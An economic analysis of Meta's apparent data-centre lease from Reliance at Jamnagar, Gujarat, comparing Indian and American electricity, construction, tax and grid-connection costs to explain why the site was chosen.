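A large data centre with a steady load would pay about 7.45 rupees (7.9 US cents) per kilowatt-hour for grid power in Gujarat. The basic energy charge is 4.30 rupees under the Gujarat Electricity Regulatory Commission's *Tariff Schedule of DGVCL MGVCL PGVCL UGVCL w.e.f. 01.04.2026* (2026). A monthly charge for peak demand adds about 0.65 rupees. Higher morning and evening prices add a net 0.05 rupees after a daytime discount and a rebate for high-voltage supply.

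The remaining 2.45 rupees is a surcharge for fuel and purchased power, which the regulator set in *Truing up for FY 2024-25 and Determination of Revised ARR & Tariff* (2026). The total excludes electricity duty, a state tax. Customers who want the utility to supply renewable power pay another 0.75 rupees.

Brubaker & Associates' *January 2026 Survey of Electricity Cost for an Industrial Customer* (2026) is the closest match for American prices, because it covers a 50MW customer running at 90% load. The bills in the table are for 1.77TWh a year.

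| Supply | US cents per kWh | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, standard tariff | 7.9 | $139m |
| Gujarat, renewable tariff | 8.6 | $153m |
| Virginia, main utility | 7.5 | $133m |
| Louisiana, Entergy | 6.1 | $107m |
| Texas, two utilities | 4.7–5.0 | $83–88m |

Power in Gujarat therefore costs slightly more than in Virginia and $50m to $56m a year more than in Texas. Average industrial prices make the comparison more favourable to India. *2025 Electricity Price Map* (Knakmuhs, 2026) gives averages of 9.45 cents for Virginia and 6.55 cents for Texas, but these include many smaller factories, which usually pay more per unit.

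American prices are also rising. The average industrial price reached 9.64 cents in August 2026, up 7.3% in a year, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). Facilities Dive (2026) reports that Virginia's average price for all customers rose 26.3% in the year to February. Gujarat kept its main tariffs unchanged for 2026-27, according to Mercom India's *Gujarat Retains FY 2027 Power Tariffs at Previous Year’s Levels*.

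Power in India looks much cheaper than in parts of Europe. Irish businesses paid 25.52 euro cents per kilowatt-hour in late 2025, or about 29 US cents at an assumed $1.15 to the euro, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus businesses pay second highest electricity rates in Europe* (2026). At that price, the data centre's yearly bill would be about $520m. But that price is for customers using at most 2,000 megawatt-hours a year, and the operator of a site using almost 900 times as much would negotiate a much lower one. Finnish businesses in the same group of small customers paid only 7.48 euro cents, close to Gujarat's price.

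### Power from Reliance

Reliance plans to supply Meta with renewable power, so Meta may not pay the standard tariff. If Reliance sent that power over the public grid as an ordinary sale, Meta or Reliance would owe a "cross-subsidy" surcharge of 1.33 rupees per kilowatt-hour. A further surcharge covers power stations that the utilities pay for but no longer need. It was 0.76 rupees per kilowatt-hour from April to September 2026, according to Gujarat Electricity Regulatory Commission's *Additional Surcharge payable by Open Access consumers* (2026).

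Together, the surcharges would cost about $39m a year. Using local distribution lines would add 0.24 rupees per kilowatt-hour, though a site this large would more likely connect to the transmission grid and pay its charges instead. To undercut the utility, a generator would have to sell its power for less than about 5.4 rupees per kilowatt-hour, before transmission charges and losses.

A dedicated line from Kutch would avoid some network charges. Reliance might also avoid the surcharges if regulators treated the data centre's consumption as Reliance's own. To match the price of power in Texas, Reliance would have to deliver it for 4.4 to 4.8 rupees, including every charge. That may become possible if the Kutch project is as cheap as Reliance hopes, but Meta benefits only if the contract requires Reliance to pass on the low cost.

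### The cost of servers

Servers and networking for 168MW would cost about $4.4bn at Epoch AI's rates. Nvidia and its competitors sell in a world market, so putting the data centre in India saves little or nothing on this equipment before tax.

| Cost | India | United States | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | $1.12bn in Mumbai | $1.65bn in Phoenix | India saves $0.53bn |
| Land | $3m at the Visakhapatnam price | $160m at a hypothetical high price | India saves up to $0.16bn |
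| Servers and networking | $4.4bn | $4.4bn | None before tax |
| Electricity each year | $139m in Gujarat | $83–133m in Texas or Virginia | India costs $6–56m more |

The construction saving equals about 12% of the cost of the first set of servers. If Meta replaced the servers every five years at the same price, it would spend $17.5bn on them over 20 years, and the construction saving would equal 3% of that.

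Meta would also receive the saving only through lower rent. If Reliance charged annual rent of 10% of the building's cost, a building that cost $530m less would reduce the rent by $53m a year, about as much as Meta would save by using Texas electricity.

Indian landlords may also want a higher return. At Adani's target of about 12%, a $1.12bn building would rent for $134m a year. At a hypothetical 8%, an American landlord would charge $132m for a $1.65bn building, so the lower construction cost in India would save Meta nothing on rent.

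Lower wages in India can't reduce the total cost much. KPMG's highest figure for running a 30MW data centre, excluding electricity, is $10.6m a year, in Britain. Even if that cost rose in proportion to size, a 168MW site would cost $59m a year to run, and lower wages could save only a fraction of that.

### Waiting for a grid connection

In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, warned that the largest new data centres could wait up to seven years for a grid connection. KPMG finds that in many major markets, access to power and the timing of connections now influence investment as much as land or construction costs do.

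If Meta had already bought the servers, a seven-month delay would waste working life worth about as much as the construction saving. If Meta hadn't bought them, it would lose the income from the computing, which is harder to estimate.

Reliance has a head start at Jamnagar because its industrial complex is already connected to the national grid. The company applied to draw 500MW from October 2024 and another 300MW from March 2026, according to an order of India's Central Electricity Regulatory Commission. Meta's building would need about 202MW, but the refinery and factories may already use much of what the connection can supply.

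The same order shows that new connections in India can also be slow. In October 2023 the grid planner granted a Reliance solar subsidiary 50MW of access starting in March 2028, more than four years later. Jamnagar's advantage therefore comes from Reliance's existing connection and its own power project. A developer without them might wait as long in Gujarat as in parts of the United States.

American sites are not always slow either, as Meta's two-year schedule for its Indiana campus suggests.

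### Users and data rules

In 2024 Meta served Indian users from Singapore, over roughly 4,000km of cable, which adds about 40 milliseconds to a round trip. The delay hardly affects a chatbot, but it matters more for calls and for apps that make several requests in a row. Local servers also reduce the traffic Meta has to carry over submarine cables.

Being close to users is a good reason to build in India but a weaker reason to build in Jamnagar, because Mumbai has more users and more networks. It also doesn't explain any work the site does for other countries.

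Data rules probably matter less. India's 2023 data-protection law generally allows companies to send personal data abroad, although the government can restrict some transfers. Since 2018 the central bank has required companies to store payment data in India, which affects WhatsApp's payment service, but storing those records takes far less than 168MW. The site might be more useful as insurance against stricter rules later.

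### The tax holiday to 2047

India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, proposed an income-tax holiday for foreign cloud companies in the budget of 1 February 2026. The holiday addresses the risk that tax officials will treat servers in India as a "permanent establishment", or taxable presence, and claim tax on part of a foreign company's profits. Taxscan's *India's New Cloud Gambit* (2026) describes this as an existing risk for foreign companies that use Indian data centres.

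The tax holiday lasts until 31 March 2047. It covers a foreign company's income from overseas customers when the company buys data-centre services from a government-approved Indian operator, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty*. India Briefing's *Budget 2026 Explainer* adds that sales to Indian users must go through an Indian reseller. The reseller and the data-centre operator still pay tax on their own profits.

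The budget also proposed a "safe harbour" for foreign companies that use a related Indian company as their data-centre operator. If the operator declares a profit of 15% on its costs, tax officials will accept the figure without detailed checks, according to Vikaspedia's *Budget 2026–27 sets the stage for India as a global hub*. Meta wouldn't need this rule at Jamnagar, because Reliance is an independent landlord.

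Meta's lease may not qualify for the main exemption. Reliance is the right kind of operator, and its "fully managed operational services" look like data-centre services. But Legal 500, a legal publisher, stresses that the exemption isn't automatic. The government must name the foreign company, and the income must come from cloud services.

If the Jamnagar data centre helped choose advertisements for users in Brazil, officials would have to decide whether that counted as a cloud service. Meta would have a stronger claim to the tax exemption if it started selling computing power to other companies. In February, EY's *Budget 2026 tax proposals and opportunities in India data centers* (2026) said the industry was still waiting for clarification on eligibility. Neither Meta nor Reliance has announced that the government has approved Meta or the site for the exemption.

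If Meta qualifies, the tax holiday could be worth more than cheap construction. The construction saving is worth about $27m a year when spread over 20 years. India taxes foreign companies at about 35%, so the holiday would save Meta the same amount if India attributed $76m of yearly profit to the servers. A higher profit would make the holiday worth more.

The tax holiday can't have started Meta's interest in India, because Meta and Reliance were reportedly in talks almost a year before the budget. The holiday may have made Meta more willing to sign, or to run foreign work at the site. It also applies across India, so it doesn't explain the choice of Gujarat.

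### Gujarat's incentives

Neither company has announced a state subsidy for Jamnagar. Gujarat exempts new industrial undertakings from electricity duty for five years from when they begin to "manufacture or produce goods", according to the text of the law on Indian Kanoon, a legal database. A data centre doesn't make goods in the usual sense, so it might need a separate exemption. If the duty were 15%, it would add about $21m a year to an electricity bill at the standard tariff.

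Gujarat's information-technology policy for 2022 to 2027 also offers data centres a capital subsidy of up to 1.5bn rupees (about $16m) and a power subsidy of one rupee per kilowatt-hour for five years. At full power, Meta's building would receive about $109m from the two subsidies. But the policy ends before the building is due to open, so the site may not qualify. Andhra Pradesh offered Google's much larger project up to $2.3bn. Gujarat may have promised Reliance more in private, but its published incentives are too small to explain the choice of site.

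### Heat, taxes and political risk

Jamnagar's heat reduces India's cost advantage because cooling the data centre takes more electricity. Each increase of 0.1 in the PUE, the ratio of the site's total power use to the power used by its computing equipment, adds about $12m a year. Cooling the site by evaporating desalinated water should limit the increase, though this works less well in humid monsoon air.

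According to Storyboard18, Turner & Townsend's report says reliable power and stronger supply chains remain challenges in India. Reliance can use its own power plants and batteries to protect Meta from grid failures, but Meta then depends on Reliance for both its main and backup power.

India charges little or no customs duty on servers but adds 18% goods and services tax. On $4.4bn of equipment, the tax would be about $790m, more than the construction saving. Businesses can normally reclaim it, especially if they export their services, but Meta would have to pay it upfront and could lose money if officials refused part of the claim.

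**Chip exports.** The United States could also restrict chip exports to India. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India. Large American cloud companies could have applied for an exemption that allowed them to place up to 7% of their AI computing in any one of those countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Meta's 168MW lease would probably have fitted within such a limit, but a much larger Indian campus might not have.

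The data centre would rely on submarine cables to serve users abroad. Many cables from India to Europe pass through the Red Sea, where cuts in September 2025 slowed internet traffic in India. Meta plans to route its Waterworth cable via South Africa, which should make Jamnagar less dependent on the Red Sea. The 2026 war in the Middle East is unlikely to have prompted the project, because Meta was reportedly discussing Jamnagar in 2025 and Reliance's announcement doesn't mention the war.

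### Which explanation fits Jamnagar

The best explanation for the lease is that India's users give Meta good reason to want more computing there, and Reliance could deliver a site by building on what it already had at Jamnagar. Reliance's existing relationship with Meta probably helped too. Reliance does not list cheap land among its reasons for choosing the site.

This explanation is weaker because Reliance is running late with its solar connection and probably with its own first data halls, so Meta may have paid for speed it won't get. But Meta could only judge Reliance's promises when it signed, and a ready industrial site would have looked valuable.

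Cheap construction may have made the rent more attractive, but it is unlikely to have been the deciding factor in Meta's choice of India. Meta's biggest campus is in Louisiana, where large customers pay less for electricity than they would in Gujarat. If India were clearly cheaper overall, Meta would have a strong reason to put its biggest campuses there.
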